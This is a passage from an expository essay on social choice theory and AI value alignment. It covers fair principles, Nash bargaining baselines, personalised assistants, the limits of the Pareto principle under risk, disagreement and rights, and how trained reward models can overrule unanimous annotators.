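They also claim that people will find it far easier to agree on norms than on a single scale for ranking all outcomes. This is plausible for general norms such as "don't harm others", but people who accept that norm can still disagree about whether a satirical story harms the person it mocks. The more precise they make the norm to resolve such disagreements, the more they have to settle the same trade-offs as they would in choosing a welfare function.

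### Fair principles for people who disagree

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they probably couldn't persuade everyone else of it, so building it into a powerful AI system would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel therefore considers several ways to choose principles fairly.

One is the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. Some support human rights because they consider life sacred, others because they think rights promote welfare. But there is a trade-off between support and guidance. Rights not to be harmed are widely accepted but don't determine which goals an AI system should prioritise, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also discusses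 a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and transparency. Interpretations of the principles differed substantially between documents, and companies produced the largest share of the documents.

Another approach is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

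The veil prevents people from favouring themselves, but it doesn't determine which rule they would choose. Harsanyi used a similar device to argue for equal weights in his sum. In the running example, someone equally likely to be Person 1 or Person 2 has an expected welfare of 8 under x and 6.5 under y, so they would choose x if they wanted to maximise expected welfare. If they wanted to avoid the worst position, they would choose y. Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about which reasoning was appropriate.

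Gabriel's remaining option is for people to discuss principles and vote on them, which could make the result legitimate as well as fair. He acknowledges that this may bring back the paradoxes of social choice. Schuster and Kilov (2025) are more pessimistic about current methods. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, they argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and AI constitutions neither adequately justify controversial outputs as moral beliefs nor give them political legitimacy.

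In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) apply the demand for fairness to two popular goals for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither goal gives enough guidance when a system deals with several parties, or adequately addresses the need to justify the system's behaviour to everyone it affects. Their alternative, as Gabriel summarised it for a seminar, is to align systems with principles that come from fair processes. It seems to follow that an assistant could please all its users and still be misaligned if nobody could justify its principles to the other people it affects.

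A fair process has to take account of differences in the strength of people's claims. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's work and on Broome's theory of fairness, argues that we should respect claims in proportion to their strength, and that algorithms should therefore sometimes decide at random. If x always wins, Person 1's claim to y never makes a difference. A lottery between x and y would give both people's claims some effect.

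### Bargaining from a baseline

Nash's theory of bargaining turns the idea of agreement into a formula. Each party has a disagreement value, which is the utility they get if there is no deal. Writing d₁ and d₂ for these values, the Nash solution is the deal with the largest product of gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Only deals that leave nobody worse off than no deal are eligible. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, list the properties that make this solution attractive: it satisfies the Pareto principle and anonymity, and changing the zero or the unit of one party's utilities doesn't change the result. The plain product of utilities does depend on the zero, since adding 10 to Person 1's numbers reversed its result. In bargaining, the 10 is also added to Person 1's disagreement value, so it cancels out.

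The formula therefore works without comparisons between people's utilities, but it needs a baseline. Suppose Persons 1 and 2 both end up with 0 if they can't agree. Their gains then equal their utilities, so y wins by 42 to 28, as it did under the plain product. Now suppose Person 2 would have 6 without a deal, perhaps because Person 2 can afford a different assistant. Option x gives gains of 2 and 8, with a product of 16. Option y gives gains of 6 and 1, with a product of 6, so x wins.

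Nobody's welfare under x or y has changed, but Person 2 gets a better outcome because they now lose less by walking away. The result switches from y to x when Person 2's disagreement value passes 3.5, and above 7 Person 2 would reject y. This makes sense as a prediction of how people negotiate, but it is troubling as an account of fairness because people who are already rich or powerful usually have better alternatives to a deal.

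Nash's theory also lets the parties agree on a lottery between x and y. The table shows the probability of y under the sum and three bargaining rules. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both people the same fraction of the largest gain each could get.

| Rule | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 0% | 0% |
| Nash solution | 75% | 32% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 57% | 43% |
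| Make the smallest gain as large as possible | 100% | 55% |

The baseline affects every rule except the sum, where it subtracts the same amount from both options' totals. Moving Person 2's baseline can matter as much as switching to a different bargaining rule. The bargain can't include Person 3 if c is also their baseline, because their gain of 0 would make every product 0. So the Nash solution also requires deciding who has something at stake.

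Contractualists reply that an agreement is fair only if its starting point is fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe two versions. In one, everyone must benefit compared with a fair initial bargaining position. In the other, which they associate with Rawls and Scanlon, we must be able to justify the principles to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. They leave the details open but think their arguments favour the more demanding kind of justification. Gabriel and Franklin also emphasise impartiality in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*. They discuss resource-rational contractualism, which holds that people often approximate an ideal agreement in ways that take little effort, and suggest that a version centred on impartial deliberation could identify principles for AI.

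The reply is right that bargaining power doesn't make an agreement fair. But if we need a theory of fairness to choose the baseline, that theory settles much of the agreement before the bargaining starts. For an AI assistant, the baseline could be having no assistant, keeping the current model's behaviour, or letting everyone build their own. Using the current behaviour would protect the people it already favours. Choosing a baseline is a smaller task than ranking every outcome, but people who disagree about the outcome have reason to disagree about the baseline too, because it affects the outcome.

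### Different systems for different people

People who can't agree on a standard may not need to share one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many uses of AI have little effect on anyone but the user. Everyone can then have a system that suits them, and all they lose is the benefit of cooperating. Suppose x and y are settings for a personal assistant, and each person's welfare depends only on their own setting. Person 1 can choose y and Person 2 can choose x, which gives (6, 14). Person 1 is better off than if both used x and no worse off than if both used y, while Person 2 is better off than if both used y and no worse off than if both used x.

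They also have political reasons for wanting many systems. A single AI that optimised everyone's combined preferences would concentrate immense power, and they doubt that any developer able to build it would have an incentive to make it impartial.

Personalisation fails as a solution when one person's system affects someone else. Baum cites a finding that an autonomous car's programming can change its energy efficiency by 13 percent per mile. If every passenger chose their preferred speed, everyone else would have to live with the extra pollution. An assistant that helps its user harass a colleague affects someone else more directly. Personalisation also doesn't satisfy people with nosy preferences, who object to what other people's assistants do.

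Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this limit. They think assistants should promote a user's interests only within norms that protect other people, and they hope that even rivals will negotiate minimal safety standards. Where there is no actual agreement, they suggest using norms that people *would* agree to. But then somebody has to predict that agreement, which means deciding whose views to model and how to measure them. Personalisation helps by reducing the number of questions that need a shared answer, but the remaining questions are often the ones people care most about.

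Separate systems may also have to deal with one another. Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of AI agents independently and then had them play simple games. In one game, the two agents had to choose the same option to get any reward. One option gave one agent a reward of 4 and the other a reward of 1, while the second option gave them 2 each. A welfare function that adds up the rewards favours the first option, while one that protects the worse-off agent favours the second. Agents trained on different welfare functions cooperated much less successfully than agents trained on the same one.

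Agents that could switch between welfare functions did better, but they were exploitable, because they ended up following whichever rule a stubborn opponent insisted on. This shows how a disagreement about fairness between people could reappear between their AI systems. The games were small and the agents knew each other's rewards, so the results aren't evidence of how often commercial systems would fail to cooperate.

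### What people accept as a fair compromise

Knowing which compromises people find acceptable is useful if agreement matters. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared the sum with the Nash product, which they treat as a contractualist rule. They asked US adults recruited through Mechanical Turk to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that affected three groups.

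In one scenario, the groups were of equal size and the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal is best by the sum and the third is best by the product. Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times or years of life. Some participants saw only the numbers, while others also saw an area chart, a volume chart or both. The option that was best by the sum had the largest area in the area chart, and the option that was best by the product had the largest volume in the volume chart. Each condition had 102 participants.

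| Charts shown | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the shared option when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |
| Area | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) | 97 of 132 (73%) |
| Volume | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) | 85 of 132 (64%) |
| Both | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) | 100 of 132 (76%) |

Random guessing would give 33 percent. Participants clearly preferred the product, and the area chart strengthened that preference even though it was designed to represent the sum. Without charts, participants often missed the option that was best under both rules, so the numbers alone were probably hard to follow. The product also did better than a rule based only on the worst-off group, and better than sums with a penalty for inequality, wherever those rules gave a different result.

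Moore and colleagues had to search for cases where the sum and the product disagree. The two rules disagreed in 162 of 19,657 scenarios that used only the amounts 1, 51 and 101, and about 17 percent of the time when amounts were drawn at random from 1 to 101. In an existing dataset of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, the rules disagreed in 89 of 12,600 cases. Moore and colleagues treat these figures as rough because they depend heavily on how one turns a problem into numbers.

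The results are stronger evidence against adding up the stated amounts than for multiplying them. In the scenario above, adding up the square roots of the amounts also favours the third proposal. The amounts are also in dollars, not welfare. If the first $51 off a medical bill helps someone more than the next $50, a utilitarian who adds up welfare could choose the third proposal too. The question's wording may also have influenced the answers, since "best compromise" suggests giving every group something, and "best policy" might not. According to Moore and colleagues, earlier experiments found that people preferred maximising the total to maximising the position of the worst off, so support for the sum depends partly on which rule it is compared with.

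The experiment also doesn't address the problem of baselines, because every proposal described improvements on the current situation, so all three groups started from zero. To test whether people accept bargaining as fair, researchers would have to make one group better off than the others if no deal is reached, and ask whether that group should therefore get more from a deal.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues (2023) apply Rawls's thought experiment to the choice of principles for AI. People who don't know their own position can't exploit a bargaining advantage, so their choices better suit the contractualist's question. But someone behind the veil might choose to protect the worst off out of caution or out of concern for fairness, and researchers have to separate these motives before they can treat the choice as a judgment about fairness.

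Even a consistent result wouldn't establish which rule is right. Gabriel stresses that we can't learn what AI ought to do just from what people believe, because they could be mistaken, as many past societies were about serious injustices. Contractualists have more reason than utilitarians to care about these judgments, since people are more likely to agree to a compromise they find fair. But survey participants have nothing at stake, and someone else could still reasonably reject a principle that 76 percent of them like. A developer who adopted the product because it was the most popular answer would be choosing a welfare function by a plurality vote of Americans on Mechanical Turk.

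## Whether unanimous preference must always bind

The Pareto principle requires an AI system serving many people to follow their preference when it is unanimous. This seems like a minimal requirement, since there are no conflicting preferences to resolve. It is harder to defend when people agree on a gamble, when they share a preference only because they disagree about the facts, or when they agree about how somebody else should live.

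### A gamble that both people want

Suppose an AI system can give each of two people a welfare of 4 for certain, or toss a fair coin and give 9 to one and 0 to the other. Both people want to maximize their own expected welfare. The toss gives each of them an expected 4.5, so both prefer it.

The *ex ante* Pareto principle applies unanimity to people's expectations before the coin lands, so it requires the toss. The *ex post* principle applies unanimity only to final outcomes. It doesn't settle this case, because however the coin lands, one person ends up with more than 4 and the other with less.

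Suppose the group ranks outcomes by the sum of square roots, which favours the worse off. Two people at 4 score 2 + 2 = 4, while one person at 9 and one at 0 score 3 + 0 = 3. Either result of the toss scores 3, so a group that averages the scores of final outcomes picks the sure option, even though both people prefer the toss.

The group could instead take the square root of each person's expectation. The toss then scores about 4.24 and beats the sure option. But this violates expected-utility theory, because the group prefers the toss even though it considers the sure option better than either result of the toss. The group would also regret its choice once the coin had landed, because it would then prefer even (3, 3), which scores 3.46, to (9, 0), and it could have had (4, 4) at the start.

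The table adds a third option, which gives 9 to the first person for certain and 0 to the second.

| How the group scores options | 4 each | Coin toss | 9 to the first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum of welfare | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Expected sum of square roots | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of square roots of expected welfare | 4 | 4.24 | 3 |

The same problem arises for rules that don't use square roots. Any anonymous rule that is averse to inequality in outcomes ranks (4.5, 4.5) above both (9, 0) and (0, 9). If the group satisfies expected-utility theory, it must then rank 4.5 each for certain above the toss. If the rule is also continuous, the group must also rank some amount slightly below 4.5 each above the toss, even though both people prefer the toss. An inequality-averse group must therefore give up either ex ante Pareto or expected-utility reasoning, whether it uses a rank-weighted or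 a prioritarian sum.

The conflict disappears if people are as cautious about their own welfare as the group is about inequality. If each person maximised the expected square root of their welfare, that figure would be 1.5 for the toss and 2 for the sure option, so everyone would choose the sure option. The group overrides a unanimous preference only when it is more averse to unequal results than people are to risk.

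Someone who favours overriding both people can say that the two agree only because they don't know who will lose the toss. The group already knows that one of them will end up with 0 and wish the group had chosen differently. Choosing the sure option also isn't levelling down, because it is better for whoever would have lost. An opponent can reply that neither person is making a mistake. Each knows the stakes and has a real 50 percent chance of winning, and neither has asked for protection.

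This reply is stronger for choices that an AI system makes repeatedly. Suppose the same choice comes up a thousand times and welfare adds up. Always choosing the sure option gives each person 4,000. Tossing every time leaves both people above 4,000 with a probability of more than 99.9 percent, and tossing ranks higher even by the sum of square roots if we apply that rule to the totals. A developer who applied the rule to each decision separately would almost certainly make both people worse off. The case for overriding unanimity is therefore strongest when a gamble happens only once and the stakes are high.

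### Fair chances

Diamond's objection to Harsanyi's theorem concerns the last two columns of the table. A group that treats the two people alike must consider (9, 0) and (0, 9) equally good. Under expected-utility theory, a coin toss between them is then just as good as either. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance, and the third method in the table also ranks the toss higher.

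This objection rejects expected-utility reasoning for the group but does not challenge ex ante Pareto. Mongin (1994) treats it as part of a debate about how utilitarians distribute welfare, which he thinks has little to do with Harsanyi's theorem. He seems to dismiss the connection too quickly, since anyone convinced by Diamond's example has a reason to reject one of the theorem's premises.

Diamond's view also has a problem, because it seems to give the group a reason to toss the coin again after it has landed in the first person's favour. At that point the group again faces a choice between giving that person 9 and tossing a coin. A supporter can reply that the second person has already had a fair chance, but this reply makes the value of an outcome depend on what could have happened instead.

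### The price of keeping both viewpoints

Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, examine what it would take to judge gambles both ex ante and ex post. They write a gamble as a table with a row for each person and a column for each way the uncertainty could turn out. The coin toss looks like this:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 9 | 0 |
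| Second person | 0 | 9 |

Ex ante Pareto makes the group's ranking separable by row, meaning that if two gambles differ only in one person's row, the group follows that person's preference. Judging outcomes ex post makes the ranking separable by column, so when two gambles differ only in what happens on heads, the group compares only the heads outcomes. Mongin and Pivato also assume that the group compares outcomes the same way in every column, that a higher number in any cell is better, that the ranking is continuous, and that the range of possible gambles is wide enough.

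Each cell is the overlap of a row and a column. An earlier theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman then implies that the ranking is separable for any set of cells, so it has the additive form from Debreu's theorem, with one term per cell. Since the group compares outcomes in the same way in every column, the columns can differ only in their weights. For two people, the group's score is

W = p₁ × (g₁(first person's number in column 1) + g₂(second person's number in column 1)) + p₂ × (the same sum for column 2) + …

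The weights p add up to 1 and work like probabilities. Each person must also rank gambles by the average of their own g, using the same weights. So everyone, including the group, must satisfy expected-utility theory with the same probabilities, although expected utility is not one of the assumptions. A group that ranks outcomes by square roots can meet both conditions only if the people themselves rank gambles by expected square roots, and the two people in the example don't.

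Some theorists had hoped to avoid the conflict by replacing expected-utility theory with a weaker theory. The theorem rules out most such attempts, because it derives expected utility from weak assumptions. It also implies separability of individuals, because the expression in each bracket of the formula is a sum with one term per person.

Mongin and Pivato describe three ways out. A group can keep only the ex ante viewpoint, keep only the ex post viewpoint (the usual choice in welfare economics), or let its ranking of outcomes vary from column to column. Diamond's view fits the first, because it makes the value of the result on heads depend on what tails would have brought.

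### Agreement for opposite reasons

Requiring everyone to use the same probabilities is demanding, because people often disagree about what will happen. Suppose two equally large groups are considering a policy. If some event occurs, the policy gives the first group 5 and the second −10. Otherwise, it gives the first group −10 and the second 5. Without the policy, both get 0. The first group thinks the event has a 90 percent chance, so it expects 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5. The second thinks the chance is 10 percent, so it also expects 3.5. Everyone supports the policy, even though it is certain to reduce the total by 5.

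A utilitarian could accept the earlier coin toss because it raised the total, but in this case even a utilitarian must override a unanimous preference. At least one group must be badly wrong about the probability, and we can see that the policy is a bad idea without knowing which.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. He imagines a poor country with old traditions whose people can have a free bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to sweep away the traditional way of life, and welcome this. The others value that way of life, but expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks their agreement gives the international organisation that would pay for it no reason to build it. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives another example, in which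 two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

Mongin argues that an observer needs a reason to rank one option above another, and that a preference alone isn't a reason. If the observer can use only people's preferences and their reasons, and the reasons conflict, nothing determines which reasons to adopt. The observer needn't oppose the bridge, but can't support it just because everyone else does.

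Such cases are common in theory. Suppose two people rank two consequences in opposite orders and give different probabilities to at least one event. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of subjective probability, there is then an event that one person thinks more likely than not and the other thinks less likely than not. An option that gives each person their preferred consequence in the case they consider more likely will appeal to both.

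Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows the bridge will end the old way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. One group likes the first effect and dislikes the second, the other group feels the opposite way, and both support the bridge on balance. Mongin again thinks their agreement carries no weight.

This extension is less convincing. If each group values the effect it likes at 3 and the other effect at −1, both gain 2 and nobody is mistaken. Most political compromises work this way. If conflicting reasons always made agreement worthless, they would also undermine some cases of the overlapping consensus Gabriel discusses, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. The objection is strongest when people's *predictions* conflict, because at least some of them will then fail to get what they agreed to.

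### Weaker versions of Pareto

Mongin considers a restricted principle, under which unanimous preferences bind only if people also agree on the probability and utility rankings behind them. This principle does not apply to the policy that loses 5 or to the original bridge. It also lets an observer combine people's preferences consistently without making anyone a dictator, which is generally impossible under the full principle when beliefs differ.

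But Mongin also gives a counterexample to it. Suppose 10 percent of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each estimates the chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball will say 10 percent, because the total is even only if the other person drew white too. If both say 10 percent, an observer can infer that both drew white balls. The total is therefore two, and the event they both consider unlikely has certainly happened.

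The restricted principle would still require the observer to adopt their judgment. The problem disappears if the two people tell each other their estimates, since each can then make the same inference as the observer. Unanimity is therefore better evidence after people have shared what they know. Annotators who judge an AI system's responses separately may be in a similar position to the two people. Each could notice a different small flaw and still prefer the response, while a developer who read all their comments would see that together the flaws are serious.

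The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a different restriction, which requires that everyone would gain under some single probability, though people don't have to agree on that probability. The policy that loses 5 fails this test because the first group gains on average only if the event's chance is above two thirds, and the second only if it is below one third.

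Mongin also discusses the *ex post* school, whose members apply unanimity to final outcomes and let the observer use separate probabilities to evaluate gambles. This avoids the problem with the urn, but the school says little about where the observer's probabilities should come from. Critics add that no outcome is truly final. A new job or a finished bridge has uncertain consequences, so it is unclear why unanimity should bind at that stage and not earlier.

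### Slight differences of belief

Even tiny disagreements about probability can prevent a group from satisfying the full principle. Suppose one person thinks an event has a 50 percent chance and another thinks 51 percent. They bet that the first will pay the second 1 if it happens, and the second will pay the first 1.02 if it doesn't. Each expects to gain about 0.01. If each also has to pay a fee of 0.001, both still want the bet, but their total is certain to fall by 0.002. A group that gives both people equal weight therefore can't approve every such bet, and rescaling the stakes gives the same result for any other positive weights.

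One might blame this on assuming that people have exact probabilities in mind. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows them to find many probabilities plausible to different degrees. Each person has a number c(p) for every probability p, which is 0 for the probabilities they find most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. The person ranks option f at least as high as option g if, for every p,

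expected utility of f under p + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g under p

Nakamura assumes that the group's ranking has this form too, and that each person cares about some difference between outcomes that no one else cares about. Under the full Pareto principle, the group's utility is then a weighted sum of people's utilities, and everyone can have a positive weight only if they all share a most plausible probability. If one person finds 50 percent most plausible and another finds 51 percent most plausible, one of them must have a weight of zero, even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible. If no two people share a most plausible probability, one person's preferences determine every choice.

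Earlier work had suggested that two people's preferences can both count if each person treats every probability in some range as equally plausible and the ranges overlap, as 40–60 percent and 50–70 percent do. Nakamura's result is harsher because c(p) does not shrink with the stakes. When a bet is small enough, c(p) outweighs any expected loss under a less plausible probability, so people bet against each other as if they had no doubts about their best guesses.

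A developer can still combine the preferences of people with slightly different beliefs, because the theorem applies only to a group that must honour every unanimous preference, including preferences for bets that nobody would think to offer. The theorem therefore seems a better reason to relax ex ante Pareto than to ignore everyone but one person.

### Giving more weight to better predictions

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, keep ex ante Pareto and change the weights instead. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it is red and Bob is 90 percent sure it is green.

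Dividing the cake equally gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this plan, but no fixed pair of weights leads to it. If Alice's share of the total weight is below one third, the robot always gives Bob the cake. If it is between one third and two thirds, the robot always divides the cake, and above two thirds Alice always gets it. (At the exact boundaries, where the robot is indifferent, the plan is still out of reach.)

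Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal for people with different beliefs exactly when, at each step, it maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁(Alice's utility) + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂(Bob's utility)

for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. Here P₁ is the probability that Alice's initial beliefs gave to what the robot has since observed, and E₁ is an expectation based on her beliefs. If the two start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. The robot scores 27 for giving her the whole cake and 20 for dividing it. When people share the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. An earlier paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), states the same result.

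The robot's plan is a clear case of spurious unanimity. Dividing the cake produces a total utility of 40, while the plan produces 30 whatever colour the cake is. Critch and Russell see the shifting weights as an advantage, because each party expects to benefit from being right and so is more willing to share a system. They hope this could help countries own a powerful AI system jointly instead of racing to build separate ones.

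That is a good argument for a contract between informed parties, who may be entitled to bet with what they own. It depends on the parties knowing each other's beliefs and still disagreeing, and on the loser being willing to honour the deal. The argument is much weaker for a system that serves the public, because Bob's lower weight applies to everything the robot does afterwards, not just to the cake. People with less access to good information could gradually lose influence over decisions unrelated to their mistakes.

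### Rights and other people's business

Unanimity can also conflict with personal liberty, even if everyone knows exactly what will happen. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, assumes that some choices should be left to one person. If you want pink walls in your home, for example, it shouldn't matter that most people would prefer white.

Sen's main example concerns a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. In Econlib's version, Mr. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Mr. Lewd read it. Mr. Lewd would most like Mr. Prude to read it, and would next prefer to read it himself. If each man has the right to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, the social ranking must place nobody reading it above Mr. Prude reading it, and Mr. Lewd reading it above nobody reading it. But both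 men prefer Mr. Prude reading it to Mr. Lewd reading it, so following their unanimous preference as well creates a cycle.

Sen proved that no rule that handles every set of preferences can always follow unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over one choice each. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has shown that this conflict can persist even if people describe the same events in different ways.

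Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to RLHF and concludes that no democratically trained model can respect every user's private preferences, and that developers should build models for particular groups. In his example, a model could say that a political party is fascist (output 1), that it isn't (output 2), or that the matter is complicated (output 3). Annotator A ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2 and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual rights means following B's preferences on 1 versus 3 and on 2 versus 3.

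This example doesn't produce the paradox. B's preferences put 2 above 3 and 3 above 1, and the only unanimous preference is also for 3 over 1, so output 2 is consistent with both. Sen's theorem needs two people who each have a protected choice. Even if A had a protected choice between 1 and 3, a cycle would arise only if B ranked the outputs 1, 2, 3, which would be a strange ranking for someone who doesn't think the party is fascist. It is also doubtful that either annotator has a right to decide what a shared model says about a political party.

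Personal settings make a better example. Suppose Mr. Prude and Mr. Lewd have separate assistants, and each can turn explicit fiction on or off in his own.

| Whose assistant writes explicit fiction | Mr. Prude's ranking | Mr. Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1st | 4th |
| Only Mr. Prude's | 2nd | 2nd |
| Only Mr. Lewd's | 3rd | 3rd |
| Both | 4th | 1st |

Mr. Prude prefers to have his setting off whatever Mr. Lewd does, and Mr. Lewd prefers to have his on whatever Mr. Prude does. If both choose freely, only Mr. Lewd's assistant writes explicit fiction. Both would rather that only Mr. Prude's assistant wrote it. They could agree to swap settings, but each would then want to change his own setting back.

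Building models for particular groups doesn't remove this problem, since two people are enough to create it. Mishra also overstates the theorem when he says any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen showed that no rule works for every set of preferences, but a rule can still respect everyone's rights and unanimous preferences when people don't mind what others do.

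The philosopher Robert Nozick replied to Sen that rights shouldn't be part of the group's ranking. In a passage that Mezzetti quotes, he says that the exercise of rights "fixes some features of the world" and that a social choice can then be made within those limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* also describes this view of rights as constraints on what institutions may do. A developer who took this view would let each man choose his own setting and use an aggregation rule only for what is left to decide. The cycle disappears because the group no longer has to rank the settings.

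This seems the right way to handle personal settings, but it doesn't reconcile rights with the full Pareto principle, because both men still prefer an outcome that neither the developer nor the rule may impose. Somebody also has to decide which choices to protect, and an aggregation rule can't be used for this if rights limit what it may determine.

Another reply is to leave nosy preferences out of the calculation. If utilities measure only how good each setting is *for* the man who uses it, and each man knows what suits him, the settings they choose freely are also the best for both. But the developer then ignores some of what people want, and some preferences about other people's assistants deserve attention, such as a preference that those assistants not help with harassment.

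### Which forms of Pareto survive

The arguments leave some versions of the principle in much better shape than others.

| What everyone agrees on | Risk | Opposite reasons | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome that is better for each person's own welfare | Survives | Survives | Survives among the options that rights leave open |
| An outcome that each person prefers by their own values | Survives | Survives, although Mongin disagrees | Fails for some nosy preferences |
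| A gamble with agreed probabilities | Fails if the group is more averse to inequality than people are to risk | Survives if people have shared what they know | Same limits as for outcomes |
| A gamble with disputed probabilities | Fails for the same groups | Fails | Same limits as for outcomes |

Annotators' choices often belong in the lower half of the table. A response to a medical question is a gamble, because nobody knows what the user will do with it. Annotators who all prefer the same response may expect it to have different effects, so a developer who wants unanimity to bind has a reason to ask them what they expect to happen as well as which response they prefer. A trained reward model can also overrule unanimous annotators by accident, and none of these arguments justifies that.

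## Why a trained reward model can overrule unanimous annotators

A reward model can score one response above another that every annotator preferred, even if no developer chose this. If each response's score were a separate parameter, the Bradley–Terry fit would order responses by Borda count and so respect unanimity. But a reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it computes every score from the same parameters, and the resulting order can violate unanimity.

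### Jokes and examples

The simplest case to study is a linear reward model. It describes each response by a list of d numbers, called a feature vector x, and a single parameter vector θ gives each feature a weight:

r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

One way to build such a model is to remove the last layer of a pretrained language model, use the remaining network's output as the features and fit only θ. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* introduced the term "linear social choice" for combining preferences under this restriction. In its framework, each annotator also has a parameter vector and ranks responses by it, but the developer sees only the rankings.

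Suppose the two features are the number of jokes and the number of worked examples in a response. Two annotators like both, and like examples twice as much as jokes. A third prefers short answers and dislikes both, and dislikes jokes twice as much as examples. Each annotator judges two responses to each of 21 prompts.

| Prompts | How the first response differs | Annotators who prefer it | Fitted score gap | Predicted share |
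|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One more joke | 2 of 3 | 0.47 | 62% |
| 10 | Two more examples | 2 of 3 | 0.81 | 69% |
| 1 | An example instead of a joke | 3 of 3 | −0.06 | 48% |

All three annotators prefer the example to the joke, but the fitted model scores the example lower because of the first 20 prompts. On those prompts, an extra joke wins two thirds of the picks, and so do two extra examples. The Bradley–Terry model treats equal shares as equal differences in quality, so on these prompts alone a joke would be worth 0.69 and a single example 0.35. Adding the unanimous prompt brings the values closer, to 0.47 and 0.41, but the joke still scores higher. With seven prompts of each disputed kind instead of ten, the example would score higher.

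The model could agree with the majority on all 21 prompts if it gave a joke a weight of 1 and an example a weight of 2. But it would then predict that 98 percent of annotators want two extra examples, when only two thirds do. Smaller weights that still favour examples would fit the disputed prompts better, but not quite as well as the weights that reverse the unanimous choice.

### The theorem

The result in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* covers a whole family of methods, called loss-based rules. For each annotator who prefers response a to response b, such a rule adds a penalty

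ℓ(r(b) − r(a))

and it chooses the θ with the smallest total. The Bradley–Terry model uses ℓ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ). The theorem needs two conditions on ℓ:

- The loss is lower somewhere than it is at zero. Otherwise, giving every response the same score would always be optimal.
- The loss is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

For any such loss, there are responses and annotators for which the best linear fit reverses a unanimous preference. Hinge loss and exponential loss, two common alternatives to Bradley–Terry, also meet the conditions. The failure can occur even when the rule has access to everyone's complete ranking, so missing data isn't the cause. Nor are the annotators' preferences too complicated for the model, since a linear score could reproduce each annotator's ranking exactly.

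The same fits also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rule to output a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair whenever the model can produce one.

The proof uses three responses with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), plus a near-copy of each. Most annotators rank these three in that order, and the rest rank them in reverse. The Bradley–Terry fit then spaces the three scores almost evenly, which puts nearly all the weight on the first feature. The near-copy of (0, 0) has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. Every annotator can prefer it to the original, but the fitted model scores it lower because it gives the second feature so little weight.

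Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to the limit that disagreement places on the size of the model's parameters. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction produces a high loss, because it gives some annotators' choices a very low probability. Within that limit, the loss falls most when the parameters fit differences that are large or come up often, so a small, rare difference can be outweighed even if everyone agrees about it.

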